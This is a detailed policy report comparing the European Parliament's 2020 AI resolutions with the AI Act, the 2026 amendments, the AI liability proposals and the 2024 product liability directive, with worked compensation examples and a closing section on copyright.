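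Article 87 of the Act repeats Article 19 of the 2020 draft almost word for word. Under both, the EU's 2019 directive on whistle-blowers applies to the reporting of breaches and the protection of those who report them. The Act has "infringements" where the draft had "breaches". This is the closest match in wording between the two texts, but it is a standard clause. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 and the EU's 2023 regulation on crypto-assets have practically the same sentence. Parliament's contribution was the decision to include the clause, first in the 2020 draft and again when it amended the Act.

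In 2023 Parliament asked for AI systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote to be classed as high-risk, except for tools that only help to organise a campaign. The Act keeps both the rule and the exception. Parliament had already singled out this subject in 2020, although worries about online manipulation of voters were widespread by then.

The 2020 resolution treated AI literacy as a matter of schooling and public information. Under the 2023 amendments (European Parliament, 2023), governments were to promote literacy "across sectors", and companies were to ensure a sufficient level among the staff who work with AI. Only the duty on companies became binding, in Article 4, and they had to meet it "to their best extent" from 2 February 2025. The Act's literacy requirement is therefore fairly different from what the resolution described.

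Parliament tried to restore a binding environmental duty from its 2020 draft and mostly failed. It had given up its 2020 plan for a public authority to assess each system's footprint. Instead, it wanted providers to document the energy a high-risk system consumed in development and was likely to consume in use, and to design systems so that this consumption could be measured. The Commission was to write a common method. Under the final Act, the Commission instead asks standards bodies to work on energy and resource use, and encourages voluntary codes. The binding duty to document energy use applies only to general-purpose AI models.

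### The word "deployer"

The Commission's proposal called an organisation that uses an AI system professionally a "user". This was a poor choice because most people would take the user of a recruitment tool to be the person typing into it. In 2023 Parliament replaced the word with "deployer", though one recital still read "providers and users deployers".

Parliament put back the term "deployer" from the 2020 draft, but with a different meaning. In the draft, a company that placed a system on the market could also be a deployer, and "user" was a separate category. The Act gives "deployer" the meaning the Commission had given to "user". The Valencia company that sells the CV tool could have been both developer and deployer under the 2020 definitions, but under the Act it is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

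In its 2020 white paper, the Commission had already described the deployer as the person who uses a product or service equipped with AI, and the expert group had used the word similarly in 2019. Both uses are closer to the Act's definition than Parliament's was.

### Who decides whether a system is high-risk

Under the Commission's list, any system for a listed use was automatically high-risk. Companies complained that the list would cover trivial software, such as a tool that only sorts incoming documents.

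In 2023, Parliament proposed that a listed system be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the authority, which would have three months to object. The negotiators kept the risk condition but removed the notification requirement. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider may decide for itself that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must record its reasons and enter the system in the EU database. A listed system that profiles people, as the CV tool does, is always high-risk.

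This falls far short of the "impartial, objective and external" assessment by a national authority that Parliament wanted in 2020. Parliament had already given up much of that demand in its own amendments, before talks with the Council began.

### Face recognition: how Parliament changed its mind

Parliament asked for roughly the same thing in 2020 and 2023 on most subjects, but it went from accepting face recognition in public places with conditions to asking for a complete ban.

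Article 12 of the 2020 draft gave that permission to public authorities and barred everyone else. Three months later, in January 2021, Parliament passed a resolution on military and civil uses of AI by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*. In it, members asked the Commission to assess a moratorium on face recognition in public places.

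After the Commission proposed its ban with three exceptions, the EU's data protection authorities responded in June 2021 with a call for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public, and gave faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice as examples. On 6 October 2021 Parliament adopted Vitanov's resolution on AI in criminal law by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. It called for:

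- a permanent ban on recognising people in public by features such as gait, fingerprints, DNA and voice;
- a moratorium on police systems that identify people by their faces, except to identify victims of crime;
- a ban on police use of private face databases, with the American company Clearview AI as the example;
- an end to police predictions about the behaviour of individuals based on past data.

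The first item lists its examples in the same order as the data protection authorities did, so they are very likely its source. This text also came from a different committee. The legal affairs committee had written the 2020 text, while this one came from the civil liberties committee, which shared responsibility for the AI Act.

In June 2023 Parliament went further than its 2021 resolution. It deleted the Commission's exceptions and banned live remote identification in publicly accessible places for public and private users alike. Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, notes a single exception for recorded footage, which covers police prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation. The EPP tried to restore exceptions for live use in the plenary vote but lost.

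The national governments in the Council wanted their police to have the technology, and in December 2023 Parliament gave way. Under the Act, police may use live identification in public to:

1. search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
2. prevent an imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
3. find a suspect in one of 16 types of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

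Police must get approval from a court or independent authority before each use of real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. In an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They must also complete the fundamental rights impact assessment required by Article 27 and register the system. Police may use these systems only in countries that have passed a law allowing it.

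Three situations show how far the texts differ.

| Situation | Draft, 2020 | Proposal, 2021 | Amendments, 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police scan a station live for an armed robber | Legal, with limits | Legal with approval, if national law allows | Illegal | Legal with approval, if national law allows |
| Police search last week's footage for him | Legal, with limits | Legal, high-risk duties | Legal with a judge's approval | Legal, usually with approval within 48 hours |
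| A supermarket scans customers live for known shoplifters | Illegal | High-risk duties | Illegal | High-risk duties |

Parliament's call for a ban changed the final law. The Commission had proposed 32 types of crime and a three-year threshold, and had not required an assessment of effects on rights. But for the supermarket, Parliament got less than it had asked for in its supposedly permissive 2020 draft. Data protection law will stop most shops from doing this, but the AI Act does not.

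Parliament's position was also less solid than its final 499 votes suggest. The resolution on criminal law had passed far more narrowly than the ethics resolution, with most of the opposition on the right. Governments could see that many members would accept exceptions. I think this partly explains why the full ban was dropped while less contested ideas survived, though the governments' strong interest in policing may be enough to explain it.

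Parliament obtained some of the other bans it sought in 2023 in full and others only in part. The Act includes Parliament's ban on building face databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras, which was related to its 2021 demand about Clearview. It also includes the extension of the social scoring ban to private companies. Parliament wanted to prohibit emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education, but the Act prohibits it only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act bans crime prediction only when it is based solely on profiling or personality traits.

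### Little credit for the resolutions

The European Parliament kept the Commission's recital about ethical principles, with its footnote to the 2020 resolution, but the new recitals on literacy, biometrics and energy refer to no resolution. Members also added references to the European Green Deal, a declaration on digital rights, and the expert group's ethics guidelines to another recital. If they had used the 2020 resolution as a source for their amendments, one might expect them to cite it there too.

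On ethics itself, Parliament preferred the experts' work. Its new Article 4a set out six general principles for all AI systems. These were the expert group's seven requirements without accountability, and operators only had to make their "best efforts" to follow them. The negotiators moved the principles to a recital that names the expert group. When Parliament announced its final vote in March 2024, its press release linked the Act to proposals from the Conference on the Future of Europe, a series of citizens' panels and debates held in 2021 and 2022.

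A missing citation proves little, since members rarely footnote their amendments. Still, Parliament had every reason to advertise its own foresight and mostly didn't.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Most of the Act's rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changing them in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and the national authorities were also behind schedule.

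Parliament voted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and replaced them on 16 June with the text it had agreed with the Council, according to the Council of the EU's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026). The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

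| Rule | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, including live face recognition by police | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Same date, weaker duty since 27 July 2026 |
| Complaints, explanations, whistle-blowers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, including Article 27 assessments | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
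| National test sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Neither the Commission's proposal nor the early resolutions contained the bans in the last row. A provider breaks them if its system is meant to produce the material described there, or if people can easily and repeatedly get it to do so and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions.

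Of the provisions Parliament restored, the AI literacy duty was weakened the most. The Commission had wanted to drop the companies' duty and have itself and the governments encourage training instead. The final version still requires companies to "support the development" of literacy, but not to guarantee any particular level. The assessment of effects on rights remains, with small simplifications. A deployer can now refer to its data protection assessment instead of writing the same analysis twice, which seems sensible.

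The amended Act also keeps the register of high-risk systems, which loosely resembles the robot register proposed in 2017. The Commission had proposed exempting providers who use the Article 6(3) filter from registration. They must still register, but the public entry no longer includes a summary of why the provider considers the system harmless. Authorities can ask for the reasons, but journalists and rejected applicants cannot.

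The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines, and may open a case after a complaint under Article 85. These are the powers of the kind of regulator Parliament suggested in 2019, though they belong to the Commission rather than to an independent agency.

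The delay complicates the right to an explanation. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but it covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, a deployer that refuses an explanation has a good argument that no system is legally high-risk.

The gap could last much longer for older software. For a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date, the Act applies only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The 2026 regulation clarifies that placing one copy on the market before that date is enough for later copies of the same model to be treated the same way. If the Valencia company sells its first copy before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, the supermarket chain can use it to rank applicants for years without meeting the high-risk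 duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

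## Liability: from a draft regulation to a withdrawn directive

The AI Act sets out what companies must do to prevent harm but gives no one a right to compensation. Compensation is a matter for liability law, which the EU institutions dealt with separately. Parliament had drafted a complete regulation on AI liability two years before the Commission proposed anything. The Commission put off the central part of that draft and later withdrew its own substitute. The liability law that did pass, in 2024, revised the older rules on defective products.

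### The expert report of 2019

In 2018 the Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, made up of outside experts, mostly lawyers, to examine whether existing liability rules could cope with AI. The group's report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, published on 21 November 2019, concluded that national laws gave victims basic protection, but that the complexity and opacity of AI could make some claims too hard or too expensive to win.

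Their main recommendation was strict liability for technologies that people operate in public and that can typically cause significant harm. The operator, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from the operation, should be liable. Two companies might fit this description. A courier firm that decides to send robots out on the pavement is a frontend operator, and a technology firm that keeps defining how those robots work, through updates and continuous support, is a backend operator. The experts wanted strict liability to fall on whichever had more control over the risk.

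Operators of less dangerous systems would have a duty of care to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it. The experts also favoured compulsory insurance where harm might be frequent or severe and the operator might be unable to pay, and compensation funds for victims whose valid claims would otherwise go unpaid.

Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, objected that "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" covers too many different things for one set of rules, and that the line between high and low risk could create legal uncertainty. They also criticised the experts for relying mainly on rules of evidence instead of changing who is liable. The last criticism seems a little harsh on a report that recommended strict liability for operators, but it applies very well to what the Commission did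 with the report.

### Parliament's draft regulation

Axel Voss's request for a law on AI liability passed on 20 October 2020 with the widest margin of Parliament's four main resolutions on robots and AI. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) includes a draft regulation of 15 articles, which covers only the liability of operators. Claims against manufacturers would stay under the 1985 directive on defective products, and claims against hackers mostly under national fault-based law.

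In his first draft of May 2020, Voss (2020) explained that he had picked out this group because someone injured by an AI system in a public place usually has no contract with the company that runs it and little chance of proving that the company was careless. He compared the company to a car or pet owner, who in many countries must pay for the harm the car or animal does even if the owner did nothing wrong.

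Voss left backend operators out and treated them as producers. The committee put them back, with a definition close to the expert group's wording. The operator's duties of care also follow the experts, down to the duty to choose a system "for the right task and skills". Parliament very probably took this part of the draft from the 2019 report, but it changed one rule. The experts wanted to hold the operator with more control liable, whereas Parliament made all operators jointly liable, so that a victim could claim the whole sum from any one of them. That operator could then recover shares from the others in proportion to their control. A backend operator who already counted as a producer under the 1985 directive would remain under that directive.

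The rules depend on whether a system is high-risk. Parliament defined a high-risk system as one with a significant potential, when operating autonomously, to cause harm in a way that is random and goes beyond what people can reasonably expect. Under Article 4, the operator of such a system is liable for any harm it causes, even if the operator exercised due diligence or the system acted autonomously. The only general defence is force majeure, an extraordinary event outside anyone's control.

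For all other AI systems, Article 8 keeps fault-based liability but presumes that the operator was at fault. To avoid paying, the operator must prove one of two things:

- that the system was running without its knowledge, although it had taken all reasonable measures to prevent this;
- that it chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates.

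If a hacker caused the harm and nobody can trace him, or he has no money, the operator pays.

Strict liability applies only to systems listed as high-risk in an annex, and the annex is blank in the text that Parliament adopted. Voss's first draft had listed five kinds of system: unmanned aircraft, vehicles that drive themselves at the two highest levels of automation, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous devices for cleaning public places. If the Commission had proposed the adopted draft word for word, strict liability would have applied to nothing until somebody filled in the list. In paragraph 21 of the resolution, Parliament suggested a stopgap, strict liability for any unlisted system that repeatedly caused serious harm, but it did not include this rule in the draft's articles.

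Recruitment software, which is high-risk under the ethics draft adopted the same day, would probably not have qualified under the liability draft, because the definition and Voss's original list focus on sudden danger to strangers. A company's system could therefore have been high-risk under one draft but not the other, although the same committee wrote both. An academic commentary, *AI and Civil Liability* (2021), called the liability recommendations welcome but "perfectible".

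### Caps, time limits and insurance

Under Article 5, the operator of a high-risk system pays up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for damage to property. The lower cap also covers "significant immaterial harm", but only if it leads to a verifiable economic loss. Voss's first draft set the limits at €10 million and €2 million and did not cover immaterial harm.

The committee changed the caps from totals to per-person limits but did not finish the conversion. Voss's caps covered everyone hurt in the same operation of a system. The adopted caps apply to "an affected person", and a recital confirms that they concern a single person's harm. But members kept the next paragraph, which reduces payments to several victims in proportion if their combined claims exceed the "maximum total amounts". If a robot injures four people who each lose €800,000, a per-person cap of €2 million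 lets each receive the full amount, while a total cap of €2 million leaves each with €500,000. Under Voss's original €10 million cap, all four would also have been paid in full.

Parliament defended the low ceilings by pointing out that they apply to one operation of one system, while the 1985 directive concerns whole product lines with the same defect. (That directive allowed member states to cap a producer's total liability for such a line, but at no less than €70 million.)

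The time limit for claims over death or injury would have been 30 years from the harm. For property damage, it would have been 10 years from the damage or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ended first. For systems outside the list, national law would have governed both compensation amounts and time limits.

The draft required the frontend operator of a listed system to insure the system's operation and the backend operator to insure its services, at a level that matched the caps. Existing compulsory cover could count towards this. Parliament modelled the requirement on the EU's car insurance rules. It admitted that the technology was "currently still very rare" and worried that uncertain risks would make premiums too high for researchers and small companies.

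In 2017 Parliament had wanted a compensation fund to back up compulsory insurance, but in paragraph 25 it now rejected an EU-level scheme paid for with public money. In a recital, it only encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for two exceptional cases: disasters in which claims far exceed the caps, and harm from a system that is uninsured because nobody has yet classified it as high-risk. Voss had gone further in his explanatory statement, where he accused unnamed others of using "hypothetical scenarios" to lobby for public schemes and trusted insurers to develop new products. His colleagues, who trusted insurers less, warned that a purely market solution would probably bring a one-size-fits-all approach with disproportionate premiums, and asked the Commission to work with the industry.

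### The Commission's proposal of 2022

The Commission opened a public consultation two days before the one-year deadline for a response. On 28 September 2022, more than eleven months after the deadline, it proposed a revised directive on defective products and the *AI Liability Directive* (2022).

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive contained two measures to make existing fault-based claims easier to prove in national courts, and it would have created no new ground for a claim. The victim in such a case normally has to prove the damage, somebody's fault, and a causal link between them. With AI, the link is the hardest part to prove, because the victim may have to explain how one person's mistake led a machine-learning system to produce a particular output.

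Under Article 3, a court could order the provider or professional user of a high-risk system to disclose relevant evidence, such as the logs and documentation that the AI Act requires. The victim first had to show that the claim was plausible, and a victim who had not yet sued also had to have asked for the evidence and been refused. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care. Courts could order only necessary and proportionate disclosure and had to protect trade secrets (EU Law Analysis, 2023).

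Under Article 4, a court would presume the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, as long as three conditions held:

1. the victim had proved a breach of a duty meant to protect against this kind of damage, or the court had presumed one because of non-disclosure;
2. it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output;
3. the victim had proved that the output caused the damage.

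The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, it would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The directive would not have covered cases where a person made the final decision. If a doctor considered an AI system's advice and then gave the wrong treatment, the victim would have had to rely on ordinary law.

Parliament wanted operators to disprove their own fault but did nothing about causation, whereas the Commission left victims to prove fault and helped them with causation. The Commission said it did not want to reverse the burden of proof. It deferred the question of strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review due five years after the deadline for writing the directive into national law. Had the directive entered into force in January 2025, the review would have been due in January 2032, more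 than eleven years after Parliament's request.

In its memorandum, the Commission described the directive as a follow-up to Parliament's 2020 resolution. Von der Leyen had pledged to answer such requests with a legislative act, and the directive was one. In the legal text itself, however, the Commission attributes only one idea to Parliament, which it postponed.

### The Commission's reasons and the replies

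The Commission chose to ease the burden of proof first and later reconsider strict liability with compulsory insurance for certain AI uses. It had also considered easing the burden of proof alone, or introducing all of these measures at once.

One reason was that the products that might justify strict liability, those able to endanger the public at large, were "not yet widely available on the market". Parliament had conceded this two years earlier, which weakened its position. But delivery robots were already driving on European pavements by then, and because a law takes years to write and apply, work on it has to start before the products are widespread. A short list that the Commission could extend, as Voss had proposed, would have imposed little burden while the products were rare.

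The Commission also cited the differences between national legal traditions. This is hard to reconcile with its warning that, without EU action, companies would face 27 different liability regimes. It proposed minimum rules, which would have let countries keep stricter ones, including strict liability, so the differences that troubled businesses would mostly have remained. Parliament had asked for a regulation to avoid such differences.

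Companies' objections probably carried the most weight. The consultation drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, but a majority of businesses thought it disproportionate. Elsewhere in the same memorandum, the Commission reports that all groups except larger companies preferred a regime like the one Parliament had suggested, so small firms seem to have been less opposed than the business majority implies. The Commission feared that heavier liability would slow the adoption of AI, but it also had evidence that uncertainty about liability was slowing it. Among companies planning to use AI, 43 per cent named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other.

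BEUC, the European consumer organisation, replied that people harmed by an opaque system would still have to prove that somebody was at fault, which it considered close to impossible in practice. The German law professor Philipp Hacker called the Commission's package a "half-hearted approach". Other critics thought the directive unnecessary because victims could rely on the AI Act and the revised rules on defective products. That argument is reasonable for physical injuries, but not for harm such as discrimination, which the product rules exclude.

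### How the directive failed

Parliament named Voss rapporteur for the proposal, which left out the main idea in the 2020 request he had drafted. The proposal made little progress while the AI Act was under negotiation. In 2024 the Commission's staff updated the text to match the final Act (European Commission, *AI Liability Directive*, 2024).

In September 2024 Parliament's research service published an impact study by Hacker, requested by the legal affairs committee. He found that the Commission had considered too few options and had cut short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. He recommended a regulation that covered software in general, including general-purpose AI, and combined strict and fault-based liability. His proposal went beyond even the 2020 resolution and gave Voss an argument for reopening the question. In early February 2025 Voss started a consultation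 on what the directive should contain.

His colleagues disagreed about whether to have a directive at all. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes a lively exchange in the internal market committee on 28 January 2025. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting the committee's opinion, considered the directive premature.

Two weeks later the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme. It cited "no foreseeable agreement", according to Euronews (2025), and promised to assess whether to table another proposal or try a different approach. Voss protested that the decision would benefit large technology companies and leave everyone else with legal uncertainty. The internal market committee chose to continue its work on the proposal, but Parliament cannot stop the Commission from withdrawing one, and the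 Commission completed the withdrawal later that year.

Neither Parliament nor the Council had voted on the proposal, so the Commission's stated reason for withdrawing it was a forecast that they would not agree. Divisions in committee made this plausible, but the Commission also had other motives. It had just begun a campaign to reduce the regulatory burden on business, and in the same week the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris. Some critics suspected American pressure, but the campaign began before Vance's speech and is enough to explain the withdrawal.

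In July 2025 Parliament published another study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, by Andrea Bertolini, one of the two critics of the 2019 expert report. The history of EU policy since the 2017 resolution appears in its table of contents as "a great reversal". According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, Bertolini proposed strict liability for the providers or deployers of high-risk systems, possibly in a regulation. They could not avoid liability by pleading due diligence or blaming an "autonomous activity, device or process", a phrase from Article 4 of the 2020 draft.

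The debate was open again in autumn 2026. Incidents involving AI agents had raised the question of who is responsible when a system causes harm, even during testing, according to the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). In it, Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's rapporteurs, discussed the gaps that the withdrawal had left and the case for a new approach. A week later the centrist groups that support von der Leyen were split over bringing the rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission had not proposed a replacement.

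### The directive that became law

The other half of the 2022 package became law as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive on defective products. Manufacturers are still liable regardless of fault. According to the recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software now counts as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software falls outside the rules unless someone supplies it commercially.

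When assessing whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. Under the 2024 legislation, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, whereas Parliament had floated electronic personality for such cases in 2017.

The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but with considerable help. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if:

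- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

If proof remains excessively difficult, for example because the victim would have to explain how an AI system works internally, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

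Parliament had asked for much of this in paragraph 8 of the 2020 resolution.

| Paragraph 8, 2020 | Directive of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Assess whether the directive should become a regulation | Still a directive, but member states may not set stricter or looser rules except where it allows |
| Clarify whether digital content and services are products | Software is. A digital service counts only if a product needs it to function. Media files do not count |
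| Adapt the concept of damage | Adds loss of private data and medically recognised psychological harm |
| Adapt the concept of defect | Adds learning after sale and cybersecurity |
| Treat developers, service providers and backend operators as producers | Covers developers and providers of connected services, but not operators as such |
| Consider reversing the burden of proof in clearly defined cases | Presumptions that the manufacturer can rebut |

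The match is close, but the Commission was already considering most of what paragraph 8 asked it to consider. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) cites the Commission's 2018 evaluation, which found that the old definitions were hard to apply to software, that victims struggled to prove complex cases, and that the rules excluded too many claims, such as those for property damage below €500. The Commission had started that review before Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution. It had also raised the definition of a product and the burden of proof in a report accompanying the February 2020 white paper, which Parliament listed among its sources that October. This report classes the idea as carried over, though the Commission's own review explains the result better than the resolution does.

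The new directive also had a one-day gap. It originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive continued to apply to products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the date to "after 8 December". Member states must have national laws in place by 9 December. Austria was going to miss this deadline: five days before it, the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article on an Austrian business blog. Until Austria passes its law, the directive normally creates no duties between private parties there, so victims may have to rely on the old rules or sue the state for being late.

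### A delivery robot hits a pedestrian

Suppose a courier company uses small robots to carry parcels along the pavement. The manufacturer sends out an update that makes the robots worse at detecting people against low sun. The courier company installs it as instructed and monitors its robots properly. One robot runs into a woman, breaking her hip and destroying her phone, worth €400. Her medical care costs €80,000, she loses €240,000 in earnings, and a court would award her €60,000 for pain and suffering, which brings her losses to €380,400. Compulsory car insurance would not pay for them, because the EU rules on it do not cover light vehicles that move at walking pace.

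Under the 2020 draft, the woman's claim depends on which systems are added to the blank list. Voss had named parcel delivery drones as a case for strict liability in the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk AI systems*, and his original list included autonomous robots, so this example assumes that pavement robots are added. The woman then has to prove only that the robot injured her. The courier company's insurer pays for her care, her lost earnings and her phone, a total of €320,400, far below the cap. The draft does not provide compensation for pain and suffering as such. The courier company can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

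If the robot is not on the list, the draft regulation would presume that the courier company was at fault, but the company would owe nothing if it proved that it had chosen, monitored and updated the robots properly. Installing the update that caused the accident would even support its defence, because it has to prove that it installed all available updates. The woman would be left with a claim against the manufacturer under the 1985 directive.

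Under the 2022 proposal, the woman has to find someone at fault. The courier company did nothing wrong, so she turns to the manufacturer. The robot probably counts as high-risk because AI controls a safety function in a machine, and the court orders the manufacturer to hand over its test records. If the records show that the manufacturer never tested the update in low sun, she can argue that it breached the AI Act's requirement of accuracy and robustness. The court then presumes that the poor testing led to the robot's failure to stop. The manufacturer owes her whatever national law allows, here the full €380,400, unless it can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a properly tested version would have hit her too. If the tests were thorough and the manufacturer met all its duties, she gets nothing under this directive.

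If the robot reached the market on or after 9 December 2026, in a country that has its new law in place, the woman can claim against the manufacturer without proving fault. Driving into a pedestrian in daylight may well count as an obvious malfunction, in which case the court presumes a defect. The manufacturer cannot argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because it remains responsible for its own updates. It owes the full €380,400, with no cap on the total and no minimum claim for the phone.

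If the robot reached the market a week earlier, the 1985 directive applies. The woman must prove the defect without the help of presumptions, the manufacturer can argue that the defect arose only with the later update, and the phone falls below the €500 threshold. Unless she proves negligence, she might recover nothing from the manufacturer. An update that substantially changes a product can make it count as newly placed on the market, which might bring an older robot under the new rules. Lawyers will argue about which updates qualify.

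| What the woman receives | 2020 draft, robot listed | 2020 draft, not listed | 2022 proposal | Directive of 2024, new robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer tested badly | €320,400 from the courier company's insurer | Nothing from the courier company | €380,400 from the manufacturer | €380,400 from the manufacturer |
| Nobody was careless | €320,400 from the courier company's insurer | Nothing from the courier company | Nothing | €380,400 from the manufacturer |
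| Manufacturer is bankrupt and uninsured | €320,400 from the courier company's insurer | Nothing from the courier company | Nothing | Nothing, unless another liable company or a national scheme pays |

The 2020 and 2022 columns leave out any claim under the rules on defective products, which would have existed alongside both.

The 2024 directive is better for this victim than Parliament's draft as long as the manufacturer can pay. It covers more of her losses and does not depend on a list. The manufacturer could hardly rely on the defence that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, since low sun is not new. But the directive does not cover the courier company, which chose to put robots among pedestrians and profits from them. She could sue the company only under national law, which in many countries means proving negligence.

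A victim who is not physically injured has much less protection. The woman whose CV the supermarket's software ranked 212th cannot use the directive, because discrimination and purely financial losses do not count as damage. The AI Liability Directive would have let a court order the supermarket chain or the software company to disclose evidence about the tool. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, and disclosure would have given her a way to get those facts.

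### What remains of insurance and the funds

| Parliament's draft, 2020 | Commission, 2022 | Law in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for operators of listed systems | Left to a review | Nothing for operators | Dropped |
| Presumed fault for other operators | Presumed causation, once the victim proves fault | Nothing for operators | Changed, then lost |
| Producers must give victims information | Courts can order disclosure | Courts can order disclosure, for any product | Changed |
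| Caps of €2 million and €1 million | None | None | Dropped |
| Compulsory insurance | Left to a review | Nothing new | Dropped |
| Temporary national compensation funds | Nothing | Member states may use or create schemes | Restored, as an option |

Insurance was the most durable of Parliament's liability ideas. Parliament asked for it in 2017 and again in 2020, and between those requests the Commission's own experts recommended it for some risks. The example of the bankrupt manufacturer shows why insurance matters more than who is legally liable. The Commission never rejected the idea on the merits, but left it to a review that was lost when the directive was withdrawn.

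The directive makes the funds optional. Under Article 8, a country may use an existing compensation scheme or create a new one for victims who get nothing because no company is liable, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Such a scheme should "preferably" not use public revenue. Parliament had taken a similar position on public money in 2020, but finance ministries usually hold that view anyway.

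By 9 December 2030 the Commission must report on how the directive is working, including whether companies can get product liability insurance. It does not have to consider making that insurance compulsory.

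## Intellectual property: from the 2020 resolution to duties on training data

The new directive on defective products does not cover purely financial losses, so a novelist whose books an AI company copied to train a model has to rely on copyright. Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and copyright by Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, on 20 October 2020, the same day it adopted its ethics and liability requests.

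Séjourné's text, unlike those on ethics and liability, was not a legislative request, as Agence Europe noted, and had no draft law attached. Members complained that the Commission had left intellectual property out of its white paper on AI "despite the key importance of these rights", in the English wording of *EP's Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights*.

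### Who owns what a machine makes

Under EU Court of Justice case law, copyright covers a work only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, which in practice requires a human author. A poem a model writes from a one-line prompt probably has no author in this sense, so anyone may copy it. The worry in 2020 was that a company might spend millions on a system that composes music and then be unable to stop others from copying the music.

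The European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020), an official summary, gives most weight to the difference between human works made with the help of AI and works that AI generates. The full text is more hesitant. In the Polish edition, the European Parliament's *Prawa własności intelektualnej w dziedzinie rozwoju technologii sztucznej inteligencji* (2020), members took these positions:

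- **AI as a tool (paragraph 14).** If an author uses AI only as an aid, existing law applies.
- **Legal personality (paragraph 13).** AI should not have it, because this would discourage human creators.
- **Technical creations (paragraph 15).** Those that AI generates must have intellectual property protection, to encourage investment.
- **Works that robots produce autonomously (paragraph 15).** These may not qualify for copyright, because originality depends on a natural person. If they do turn out to qualify, the Commission should support common EU rules for them.
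- **Ownership (paragraph 15).** Rights should go only to people or companies that created the work lawfully. They need permission for any protected material they used, unless an exception to copyright applies.

Parliament wanted protection for technical output and doubted it for artistic output, but did not explain where to draw the line. Software would be a hard case, since it is technical but protected by copyright. The official summary omits the exceptions in the ownership rule. These matter because EU law already had copyright exceptions that let companies copy protected works to analyse them.

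Séjourné's draft of April 2020, available in English on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2020), had suggested that certain AI-generated works could count as equivalent to intellectual works and so receive copyright. Brando Benifei, later one of the AI Act's rapporteurs, proposed deleting this, according to Parltrack's *10 Amendments of Brando BENIFEI related to 2020/2015(INI)*. The adopted text is close to Benifei's view, although after the committee vote Parliament's liberal group still described autonomously generated works as eligible for protection.

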